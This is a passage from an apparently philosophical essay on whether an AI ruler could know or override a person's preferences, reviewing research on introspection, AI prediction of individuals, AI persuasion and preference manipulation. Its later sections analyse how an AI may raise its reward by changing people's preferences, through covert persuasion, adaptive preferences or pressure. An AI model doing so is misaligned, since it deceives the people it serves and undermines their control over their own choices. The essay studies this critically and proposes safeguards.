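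People also reported influences that weren't there. The noise of a power saw had no detectable effect on how students rated a film, but 55 per cent of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices much as an onlooker would, by picking a cause that sounds plausible. They counted an explanation as real insight only if it was more accurate than the guess of an outsider given a general description of the situation. But they had deliberately chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they admitted that some shoppers, to avoid looking silly, may have denied that an item's position affected their choice. Critics who reanalysed one of the experiments found clear signs that participants had access to their own mental processes.

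These experiments do not show that the shoppers were wrong about which stockings they preferred. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans, but doubted people's explanations of what caused their choices. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused introspecting on a decision with working out afterwards what caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes introspection as covering only what is in someone's mind now or was there a moment ago. So when the resident says he would rather stay because of his neighbours, the experiments cast doubt on his reason but not on his preference. A ruler that believed his reason might move the whole street together and find that he still refused to go.

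Research on how people weigh several factors comes closer to the dispute over 50 and 80. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed this research in 1971, and Nisbett and Wilson discuss their findings. Clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from test scores, stockbrokers judged shares, and both said how much weight they gave each factor. Researchers compared these stated weights with the weights that best fitted the actual judgments. Every study that allowed the comparison found serious discrepancies, though almost all found some correspondence too. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that even the correspondence came from training, which teaches brokers what they are supposed to weigh. They suggested testing whether a broker's guess about a colleague's weights would predict the broker's own judgments as well as the broker's stated weights did.

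A villager might say that safety matters only slightly more than community but choose as if it mattered twice as much. That would be good evidence of how the villager has been choosing, but it wouldn't show which weight they should use from now on. Someone who learns that they have been overrating safety can change their choices instead of their stated weight.

### Defending a choice one never made

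In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues at Lund University showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. Participants detected only about a quarter of these swaps. The rest of the time, they explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. The Lund group called this choice blindness.

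*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) compared the wording of people's explanations for choices they had made and for choices they had never made, and found very few differences. Fluency is therefore weak evidence that an explanation describes the original choice.

The group later moved from faces, a trivial matter, to moral questions. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a survey on moral principles and current controversies. A hidden strip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements people had already rated. When the researchers asked them to explain their ratings, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own, and about half argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had first said.

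Some of these people may have noticed something odd and been too polite to mention it. Others probably trusted the page over their own memory, which is usually sensible. Filling in a survey on a clipboard also differs greatly from deciding to leave home. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people always have firm attitudes and can simply recall them.

The experimenters knew that participants had gone wrong because they had recorded each person's first answer and used it as the standard. They did not need to know the participants' minds better than the participants did. A ruler could correct a resident in the same way by showing him what he said last month, provided that someone other than the ruler kept the record.

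### Mispredicted feelings and constructed figures

The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson found that people mispredict how they will feel. In their 1998 study with several colleagues, young academics expected that being denied tenure would make them much less happy for years. But academics who had been denied tenure within the previous five years were about as happy as those who had received it. Gilbert and Wilson call this tendency to overestimate the emotional effect of events the impact bias.

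Linda Levine and her colleagues argued in 2012 that part of this bias comes from mismatched questions. People often focus on the event when they predict how it will make them feel, but researchers later ask how they feel in general. Gilbert and Wilson replied that the bias remains when the questions match. Whatever its size, the bias affects only forecasts of feeling, so the resident has reason to doubt a 50 based on expecting years of loneliness, but not one based on what he owes his neighbours.

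Other experiments suggest that people sometimes have no settled figure to report. In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered students pairs of bets with roughly equal average value, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many students chose the safer bet but then put a higher price on the riskier one, and 127 of the 173 did this every time they had chosen the safer bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show in 1979 that the result had some other explanation, but they reproduced it. Slovic and others came to think that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it, and that different questions lead to different preferences.

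Irrelevant numbers can also affect how much people say they would pay. In a 2003 study, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would pay a sum equal to the last two digits of their social security number for items such as wine and chocolates. The students then named the most they would pay, and those with high digits offered far more. Their offers were still consistent with one another, in that almost everyone offered more for the better wine. Later replications found much weaker effects, so the original results probably exaggerate how arbitrary such offers are.

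This research casts more doubt on the resident's figure of 50 than on his refusal. He could guard against this by choosing between staying and moving at various flood risks, naming the compensation he would want, and comparing both homes with a third. If every method gives moving a value between 40 and 65, staying is still better, because its value is 70. If some methods give 60 and others 78, he may have no settled preference, in which case the ruler's 80 would be no more correct than his 50. A machine might perfectly predict his answer to each wording and still have no way to tell which wording to use.

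### How well machines predict individuals

In a famous early study from 2015, Youyou Wu, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell compared how well software and people's friends judged personality. They had personality questionnaires from 86,220 Facebook users and trained software to predict the results from the pages those users had liked. The software's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with people's own ratings, compared with 0.49 for friends' judgments, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance. The software predicted how people described themselves, though headlines said that computers knew people better than their friends did.

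Language models have made it possible to simulate a person's answers to almost any question. A 2024 study simulated 1,052 American adults from two-hour interviews. The first version reported that the simulations matched people's survey answers about 85 per cent as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. The revised version, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and adds survey data. It tests the simulations on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances.

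| Source of the prediction | Agreement with the person's answer |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The simulation's score of 72.8 is 92 per cent of the person's own consistency score of 79.5, but someone who knew nothing about the person and gave the most common answer to every question would reach 75 per cent. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between that guess and the person's own consistency the simulation closes. It closes 13.5 of the 20.2 points, or about two-thirds.

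The simulations did much worse when money was at stake. Participants also played five economic games in which they could keep real money, share it or entrust it to others. Predictions based on interviews and surveys were no more accurate than assuming that everyone would make the average choice, and richer information about a person did not improve them. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how those values affect behaviour under different incentives. A ruler deciding whether to move someone would need to know which expressed values the person would make sacrifices for.

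Answers to unfamiliar questions are even harder to predict. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a public dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions, meant for building "digital twins", or simulations of particular people. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that early twins scored 72 per cent for accuracy, which is 88 per cent of people's consistency with their own earlier answers. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics from politics to luxury goods, and put the same questions to their twins.

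On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins averaged 0.748. Simulations given only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, and a model with no information about the person averaged 0.734. Random answers still scored 0.629 because the scale gives partial credit for near misses. The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the humans' answers, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. Peng and colleagues give an example of how both results can be true. If two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7, a demographic simulation might predict 3 for both, while their twins predict 3 and 5. The twins put the two people in the right order, but both methods miss each person's answer by one point.

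The digital twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, and for people whose politics were not moderate. Their answers also overstated people's acceptance of hiring by algorithm and understated how intrusive people found online targeting. A ruler that used digital twins to judge whether people minded obeying a machine might therefore overestimate their acceptance.

The revised results from Park and colleagues are better on some of these points. Their simulations agreed with the person 73 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 per cent, whereas the twins in the 19 studies were closer to the generic model than to the people they simulated. The newer model may explain part of the difference, but Peng and colleagues also tried Gemini 3 Pro and other models and saw no great improvement. The questions probably matter too, since most of Peng and colleagues'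 studies went well beyond the attitudes that a social survey covers.

Later work in 2026 is similarly mixed. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds that a low average error often means only that a model is predicting how people usually score. It finds clear evidence of individual prediction for only a few combinations of model and personality trait. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared models with people who could revise their opinions after reading other people's comments. None of the models reproduced the participants' starting positions. Even some models that did well when given the real starting positions revised their answers more often and in smaller steps than people did, and could not predict which comments people would find most convincing. This is a serious limitation for a ruler that wants to know what the resident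 would think after hearing the arguments.

Language models can predict a person's choices poorly even when they have enough information to do better. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 examples of how one person would allocate a kidney between patients, and the models barely improved at predicting that person's other choices. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples got 82 per cent right, or 76 per cent when people could also decline to decide. A superintelligence would presumably learn at least as much from the examples, so language models' current scores are a poor guide to how well it could predict people's choices.

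### Guessing what patients want

Hospitals already have to act on predicted preferences when a patient cannot speak. A relative or other surrogate is usually supposed to choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into the question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. Surrogates often predict the patient's decision wrongly. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies in which patients and surrogates answered the same hypothetical questions, and found that surrogates gave the patient's answer 68 per cent of the time.

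Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed that software could better predict patients' preferences by using the known preferences of similar people. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports a first working version, built with data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. It predicted whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped with up to 70.6 per cent accuracy, and was more accurate than their partners. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences about care at the end of life. A predictor with 70 per cent accuracy may be almost as accurate as a patient's own statement from some time ago, although the two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the questions and time spans differ.

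Some critics objected that predicting a patient's wishes from statistics about similar people fails to respect the patient as an individual. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing the P4, a language model trained on the patient's own writings and records. They intend it to inform relatives and doctors, who would still make the decision.

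Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, poses a dilemma for the proposal. If a patient wrote about their views on life support in emails, the family can read those emails, along with their dates and context. If the emails contain nothing relevant, the model will fill the gap with what people in general tend to want, in a style that sounds like the patient. Marchegiani would instead have AI search the records and show the family the patient's own words.

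This is a good argument for showing people the evidence, but the two cases leave out a large middle ground. Park and colleagues found that their interviews directly answered only about one survey question in ten, but gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Someone's remarks about independence, religion and a dying parent may together indicate a view on life support that none of them states. Marchegiani could object, as Villiger does, that such inferences rely on generalisations about other people, but a wife also relies on these when she guesses what her husband would want.

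The designers must also choose what to predict. The builders of one resuscitation predictor wrote on a BMJ blog that they had to choose between predicting the instruction in a patient's file and the one the patient would have wanted. Ben Schwan raised the related question of whether to predict the choice a patient would make or the choice that best fits the patient's values. Someone with a morbid fear of needles, for example, might refuse an injection that would let them live as they wish. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues side with values over the predicted choice in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026).

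That answer makes the tool harder to test. Researchers can test predictions of what patients would say by putting hypothetical cases to healthy people and counting the matches. But if the tool is meant to look past fear and weakness of will, a mismatch may be a success. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that predictions are also hard to check for patients who really are incapacitated, because those who die can never confirm or deny the prediction and those who recover may have changed because of the illness. They argue that the best available tests use hypothetical cases and people who lost capacity shortly after researchers recorded their preferences.

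According to a web page by the National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* project, participants agreed with an early prototype 86.7 per cent of the time. This agreement is a test of the predictions if participants answered before seeing them, but participants who saw them first may simply have accepted the prototype's advice.

### Living with a device that predicts

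Some brain implants already warn a few people with epilepsy when a seizure is likely, so that they can take medicine or get somewhere safe. In interviews, some patients said they ignored the implant or wanted it removed. They had lost trust after early predictions turned out wrong, and then stopped giving the device the feedback it needed to improve, which made its predictions worse. Others trusted it so completely that they came to feel merged with it.

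These reports come from too few people to show how common either reaction is. But the implants' predictions could be checked against whether a seizure happened, and a predictor of preferences would lack such a check. A patient who has merged with a seizure detector will still discover its false alarms. Someone equally attached to a device that predicts what they want might come to agree with its predictions, as Kate did with her therapist. The device's measured accuracy would then rise even if it had learned nothing about what the person wanted before.

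### When a machine could be right and the person wrong

Nearly all the scores in this research compare a prediction with what the person says. This suits researchers who want to simulate surveys, but the scores cannot show that a machine is more accurate about people than they are about themselves, because every disagreement counts as the machine's error. Ralph, the professor who is wrong about his own view of women's intelligence, would answer a survey with the view he thinks he holds. A machine that correctly identified his actual view would be marked wrong.

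Comparing a machine with people's own consistency helps a little. Suppose someone has a settled view on a yes-or-no question and reports it correctly 90 per cent of the time, with random slips. Two of their answers will agree with a probability of

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If a person gives their settled view 90 per cent of the time, a machine that always predicted that view would match today's answer 90 per cent of the time, more often than the person's own answer from two weeks ago would. A score above people's own consistency would therefore suggest that the machine was predicting something steadier than a single reply. None of the simulations by Park and colleagues achieved this on the social survey, where the best scored 75.2 per cent and participants' own consistency was 79.5 per cent. Even a score above that would show only that the machine could filter out slips. If someone gives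 the same mistaken answer every time, this measure counts it as their settled view.

A better test would look only at cases where the machine and the resident disagree about what he wants. The machine would record its estimate in secret, and the resident would give his own answer. He would then get time, relevant facts and conversations with people he trusts, under conditions he had approved in advance and that the ruler did not control. Afterwards, he would say whether his original answer had misjudged what he wanted at the time or whether he had changed his mind since. The machine would be right if he came to agree with its estimate and said it had been true all along.

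Some people would retract their answers even if the machine had agreed with them, so researchers would need a comparison group. Suppose the machine disagrees with 100 residents, and 60 of them later say they had misjudged themselves in the way it predicted. If only 10 in every 100 residents it agreed with also retract, its disagreement is a real sign that a resident may have misjudged themselves. But a ruler that overrode all 100 would still have wronged the other 40, who were right to object.

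The resident would need his original words in front of him during the review, because the choice-blindness experiments show how easily people accept a false account of what they used to think. Even then, he might be unable to tell whether he was discovering something about his old preference or making a new decision, and an agentialist would say that there is sometimes no difference. Behaviour and brain scans can't replace his verdict, because neither shows what he wants until someone has decided which of his actions or reports to trust.

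Even this test uses the person's own word as the standard, but it takes his word later, when he is better informed. Good results would give the ruler a reason to tell the resident that people in his position often come to think they were mistaken, and to ask him to take more time. The results would not yet show that he would come to think so too.

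## Whether the ruler could change preferences it cannot refute

The ruler has to stay out of such a test because it might change what the resident wants instead of finding out what he wants. Suppose he values staying at 70 and moving at 50, and the ruler cannot show that he is wrong to value moving at 50. If the ruler brings him to value moving at 75 over the following year, he will agree to go even though nobody has answered his objection.

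First-person authority would not protect him, because once he sincerely says 75, hearers should presume that he is right about that too. A right to refuse would not help either, because he no longer refuses. But people do not usually treat consent obtained by fraud as valid, so it matters how the ruler changed his preference.

### Reasons, tricks and sour grapes

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them to avoid that process. If the ruler shows the resident round the new estate and he likes the people he meets, it has given him a reason to move, but if those people are actors it paid to be friendly, it has manipulated him.

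Deception seems too narrow a test, though. The ruler could tell him only true stories about old people falling on steep stairs, and tell them late at night when he is anxious. A wider definition would count any influence that bypasses a person's judgment as manipulation, even if it involves no lie. But the risk of falling is also a good reason to move, so the same story can both inform him and make him more anxious.

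The ruler could also change the resident's surroundings without directly altering his mind. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, in which people's wants shrink to fit what they can get, usually without their noticing. He uses it to criticise utilitarianism, because a ruler that only added up satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping grapes from a fox who had stopped wanting them. In the village, the ruler could close the shop and cut the bus service. A few years later, the resident might say that he had never much cared for the place, although nobody had lied to him or argued with him.

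Adapting isn't always a mistake. Elster contrasts the fox with people who deliberately train themselves to want what is possible, as the Stoics recommended. The fox's new attitude rests on a belief that the grapes are sour, which someone could correct by giving him one to taste. It would be harder to know what to do for a fox who tasted one and found that he no longer liked grapes.

### How far a conversation moves people

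Most of the evidence on AI persuasion is about political opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals. They then discussed the proposal by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The AI moved them about 13 points further towards the proposal than a chat about a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved them 8.3 points, and 9.7 after coaching that let the debaters practise against the AI.

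The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost uncorrelated with how much of what they heard was inaccurate.

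In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. But at follow-up, a median of ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new donation decision was undetectable after about four and a half months.

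People who have been misled may feel that they have learned something. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The models could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, and people rated the model that argued for the conspiracy as more informative than the one that argued against it. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief, and instructing the model to be accurate prevented most of it. So the resident's feeling that the ruler has taught him a lot about the estate would be poor evidence that it has, even without the general reasons to distrust a brilliant debater's success.

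Covert persuasion had much less effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an open attempt to persuade them. A ruler could do so. It might require anyone who appeals to discuss the case with it first, and it could keep trying to persuade them for years.

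### Choices about people's own lives

People can change their opinion about tax policy without changing much in their own lives. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to the resident's. They recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who were undecided between two options in their own lives, such as two careers or whether to move to another city. Most then talked for 7 to 10 minutes with an AI that played their future self, with an aged version of their face and a copy of their voice. The AI described a life 30 years later in which one of the options had gone well.

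| What participants did | Change measured | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met only the self who chose option A | Switched to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| Met only the self who chose option B | Switched to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| Met both | Switched either way | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| Met both, and a third who chose an option the AI suggested | Chose that option, or something new | 20.0% | 2.7% |

The one-sided conversations moved people about ten points towards whichever future they presented, though each group had fewer than 40 people and both results narrowly missed statistical significance. Eight of 40 people chose the AI's own suggestion, while one of 37 chose something new without it. A ruler might therefore have more influence by proposing something the resident had never considered than by arguing about the estate. But the participants were young people who had not made up their minds,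 and a man who has lived by the river all his life would probably be harder to persuade. The researchers also did not check whether anyone acted on the new choice.

AI can also affect what people treat as important without recommending anything. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 Americans advise strangers on dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner preferred to stay. Some first discussed the dilemma with a chatbot instructed not to promote any values or suggest an answer. They then gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than people who had read a fixed AI-written summary, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, but it might still matter if the ruler asked for the resident's decision at the end of the conversation.

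People seem to act on such conversations. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes work from 2025 in which people reported following an AI's advice about health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. It also cites evidence that people rarely adopt moral advice when the AI justifies it badly, so they are not simply obeying.

Talking to an AI can lastingly change whom people want to talk to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that, among people who discussed personal matters with an AI every day for 28 days, the share who wanted to discuss them with an AI rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent. The share barely changed among those who kept to other subjects. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), three weeks with a flattering AI narrowed the gap between how much people wanted advice from AI and how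 much they wanted it from friends and family, mainly because they felt that the AI understood them. The resident might similarly lose interest in talking to the people best placed to notice that he had changed.

### How a well-meaning ruler could gain by it

A ruler needs no bad motive to do any of this. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that an AI may influence people's preferences simply because it is trying to satisfy them. Most methods for aligning AI assume that a person's preferences stay fixed. Carroll and colleagues let them change, and let the AI's own actions change them. If the AI scores each period by the preferences the person has at the time, it maximises

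Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ)

Here sₜ is the situation in period t, aₜ is what the AI does, and θₜ is the person's state of mind, including what they want. R is how highly the person in that state of mind rates the result. Because aₜ can affect later values of θ, the AI can raise the total by improving the person's situation or by making the person easier to please.

In one example, an AI decides whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the idea and scores the first showing at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores every later showing at +100. Over three or more periods, the AI does best by converting him.

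The flood case works the same way. Suppose the flood risk stays the same and the ruler scores each year separately. The resident values his first year on the estate at 50, and by the second year the ruler has brought him to value it at 75. Over n years, moving him is better than leaving him at home, by this measure, when

50 + 75(n − 1) > 70n

which means when n is more than 5. A ruler that looks six years ahead will move him and change his mind, while one that looks only a year ahead will leave him alone. But short-sighted systems have their own temptations. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which pleases people now and makes them trust the system less later.

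The obvious solution is to tell the ruler whose preferences count. Once the resident has settled into his new state of mind, four possible rules score a year like this:

| Whose preferences count | Leave him at home | Move him and change his mind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| His earlier ones | 70 | 50 | He stays |
| His later ones | 70 | 75 | He goes |
| The average of the two | 70 | 62.5 | He stays |
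| Both, and each must favour the move | 70 | 50 and 75 | He stays |

Counting only his later preferences gives the ruler a strong reason to manipulate him. Averaging them with his earlier preferences helps, but a large enough change would still decide the outcome. If the ruler could bring him to value moving at 95, the average would be 72.5 and he would move.

Bob's earlier preferences protect him here. But if he were already a conspiracy theorist, an AI that followed his starting preferences would work to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from Parfit, in which Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. An AI guided by that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

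Requiring both to agree resembles a rule that Carroll and colleagues propose, under which an AI may act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to the AI doing nothing. This rule often forbids the AI to act at all. The AI would have to leave the resident at home even if an honest visit to the estate had changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either permits influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be much use.

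They also point out that the same equations can describe good or bad influence. A rise from 50 to 75 is the same in the formula whether the resident made friends on the estate or the ruler frightened him. So no rule that uses only the two figures can distinguish honest learning from manipulation.

### Earlier statements, warnings and time away

Before the ruler accepts the resident's new answer, people might require it to show him an independently kept record of his earlier answers. The record would show that he had gone from 50 to 75, but not why, so it would be useful for triggering a review but a poor basis for simply restoring the 50.

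A rule could instead require the ruler to announce what it is trying to do. The evidence on such warnings is mixed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a card that told people a chatbot intended to persuade them about a British policy and showed them its instructions. It reports that disclosing the intent reduced persuasion. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a warning did not detectably weaken an AI's effect on conspiracy beliefs, which still fell by about 9 points. Telling the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments sharply weakened the effect. Perhaps warnings matter less when the speaker has good evidence, which would be encouraging. But if a warning leads a resident to discount everything the ruler says, the resident will also discount its good reasons.

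He could also spend three months thinking it over with his family, out of the ruler's reach. Carroll and colleagues consider a rule that goes by the preferences a person would have had without the AI, and time away would be a rough way to find those out. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how persuasion fades, and their results suggest that time away would undo a good deal of it. That would not show that the persuasion was dishonest, because people forget good reasons too. The rule also excludes anything worthwhile that he could have learned only from the ruler. After decades under its government, his family's opinions might owe as much to the ruler as his own do. Time away would not remedy sour grapes either, because the shop would still be closed when he returned.

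### An AI that asks questions

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, tries to describe influence that leaves people in charge of their own judgments. He contrasts rhetoric, which changes minds for a purpose whether or not the result is true, with Socratic inquiry, in which a question leads someone to change their view by their own standards. Anyone can think of the question, as long as it helps the person towards what he calls erotetic equilibrium, a state in which their judgment would survive an appropriate range of further questions.

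His example is a hungry man in a hurry who usually orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would choose the same if he thought about it for longer. If the delivery app shows him a large sign about today's most popular dish, he may order that for fear of missing out, a reason he would not stand by after reflection. Even an accurate sign can therefore lead him away from a stable judgment.

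Koralus wants AI to behave like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the important questions but doesn't try to convert them. Tutor and student may still disagree at the end without either having failed. He also wants people to control their own AI systems, with strong privacy and a choice of suppliers. That would give the resident an adviser that did not work for the ruler.

This remedy comes closest to separating learning from manipulation. If the actors on the estate won him over, his new preference should collapse when he asks who they were, but it should survive if he changed his mind because he made real friends there. The late-night stories are a less clear case. If asked whether he would worry as much about the stairs on a sunny morning, he might find that the worry was sound or that he felt it only because it was late.

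But someone has to choose the questions. Koralus accepts that a sophist can look like a philosopher and that nobody can fully settle which questions are appropriate, though he thinks communities of inquirers usually develop a shared sense of this. The chatbots that Rahman and colleagues tested were meant to be roughly this kind of thinking partner, and they still shifted people's priorities. A resident might also have two stable answers, one if he thinks first about his neighbours and another if he thinks first about his health, and a superintelligent tutor could lead him to either using only fair questions. Adaptive preferences may also survive such questioning, because a man who has really stopped caring about the village can answer every question about it truthfully.

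### How to tell a push from a lesson

An experiment could measure part of the difference using 200 residents who have to decide whether to move. One AI gives half of them the best case for moving, and an equally able AI gives the other half the best case for staying. Residents are assigned at random, so if 70 of the first hundred and 30 of the second choose to move, the 40-point gap comes from which AI spoke to them. All of them then hear the other side, learn what methods each AI used, and spend some months away from both AIs before choosing again.

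If the figures become 52 and 48, most of the gap came from hearing only one side, and the second answers deserve more trust. If they remain at 70 and 30, whoever reaches people first can give them a lasting preference, and the ruler should not cite their agreement as support for its decision. Even then, the ruler might not have manipulated them, because ordinary life also changes people by chance, as when someone may love a town only because they happened to take a job there.

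Sour grapes can be tested with a different trial, in which someone reopens the shop, restores the buses and asks the resident again after a year. If he then wants to stay, the closures caused his indifference. This trial is impossible once the ruler has demolished the village, which is a reason to forbid the ruler from taking irreversible actions based on preferences it helped to form.

The remaining disagreement would be about which kinds of influence people are willing to accept, which is itself a question about what they value. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models should include people's preferences about how their preferences change. The resident could allow the ruler to change his mind by showing him the estate but not by closing his shop. He would need to state this before the ruler started and leave a record with someone else, because otherwise the ruler could change this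 preference too.

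## What one person's preferences can settle when others are affected

Suppose the ruler has not altered the resident's preferences and fully believes what he says about them. He values staying at 70 points and moving at 50. If each point represents $1,000 that he would give up to get the outcome, staying is worth $20,000 more to him than moving. But if the river floods, a crew has to rescue him by boat, at a cost of $100,000 including the danger to the crew, their time and their equipment. With a flood risk of 0.3, the expected cost to other people is $30,000.

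The ruler orders him to move. It is using his own figure, so he can't complain that it has misread him, and he may also accept its estimates of the flood risk and the rescue cost. He still loses by $10,000. All he can dispute now is how much his interests count against other people's. If w₁ is the weight on a dollar of benefit to him and w₂ the weight on a dollar of loss to the others, he should stay when

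20w₁ > 30w₂

so a dollar to him has to count for more than 1.5 times as much as a dollar to them. He might have an argument for that. Perhaps he is much poorer than they are, or perhaps he thinks one person's loss of a home matters more than the same sum spread thinly over many taxpayers. But first-person authority doesn't help him here. He can say with authority how much he cares about his home, but not how much his caring should count against the crew's safety, and the crew have the same authority over their own minds.

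### When nobody may question the figures

If a ruler adds up whatever people say they want and has to accept every figure, whoever names the largest number wins, so people have a reason to exaggerate. If the resident claims that moving is worth only 10 to him, his gain from staying appears to be $60,000, which is more than $30,000, so he stays. The crew can reply that they dread the river and would pay $90,000 to keep off it.

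Davidson's presumption that people are right about their own minds doesn't solve the problem of lying, because a liar can know his own mind. Under Doyle's test, the ruler could reject a report if it had evidence that the report was false and evidence of what had gone wrong. Wanting to win would explain a false report, but everyone who appeals wants to win, so the motive alone doesn't show that a report is false.

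The same problem arises when companies train AI models on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single dishonest participant can, in the worst case, make the resulting system almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In the paper's example, someone who disagrees with everybody else gains influence by pretending to care strongly about a feature that nobody cares about. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) finds that groups sharing one model can usually gain by misreporting their preferences, for instance by exaggerating their dislike of their least favourite answers.

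The ruler could ask only for rankings, which contain no numbers to inflate. With two options this works, since nobody gains in a majority vote by voting against the option they prefer. But a majority vote doesn't measure how much people care, and the crew outnumber the resident.

People can also have reason to lie when they rank three or more options. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, proved a theorem about any rule that accepts every possible set of rankings and always picks exactly one winner without using chance. If at least three options can win under such a rule, then either one particular person always gets their favourite among those options, or someone can sometimes get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

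Suppose seven villagers are choosing between moving the village, building an embankment and installing a siren. Three rank moving first and three rank the embankment first. The seventh prefers the siren, then the embankment, then moving. If the option with the most first places wins, and ties go to moving, the village moves if everyone votes honestly. But if the seventh villager ranks the embankment first, the embankment wins. This is easier to excuse than the resident's false 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports that Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees see little wrong with this sort of manipulation, because the voter is backing a compromise they really prefer to the likely winner.

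The theorem doesn't apply to some decisions. Suppose the villagers are choosing the height of an embankment, and each prefers heights closer to their own ideal. The ruler can then build to the middle request. If that is three metres, someone who wants four gains nothing by asking for ten. Even where the theorem does apply, people need to know a good deal about other voters to gain from lying, and working out the best lie can be very hard, though a capable AI adviser would make it easier.

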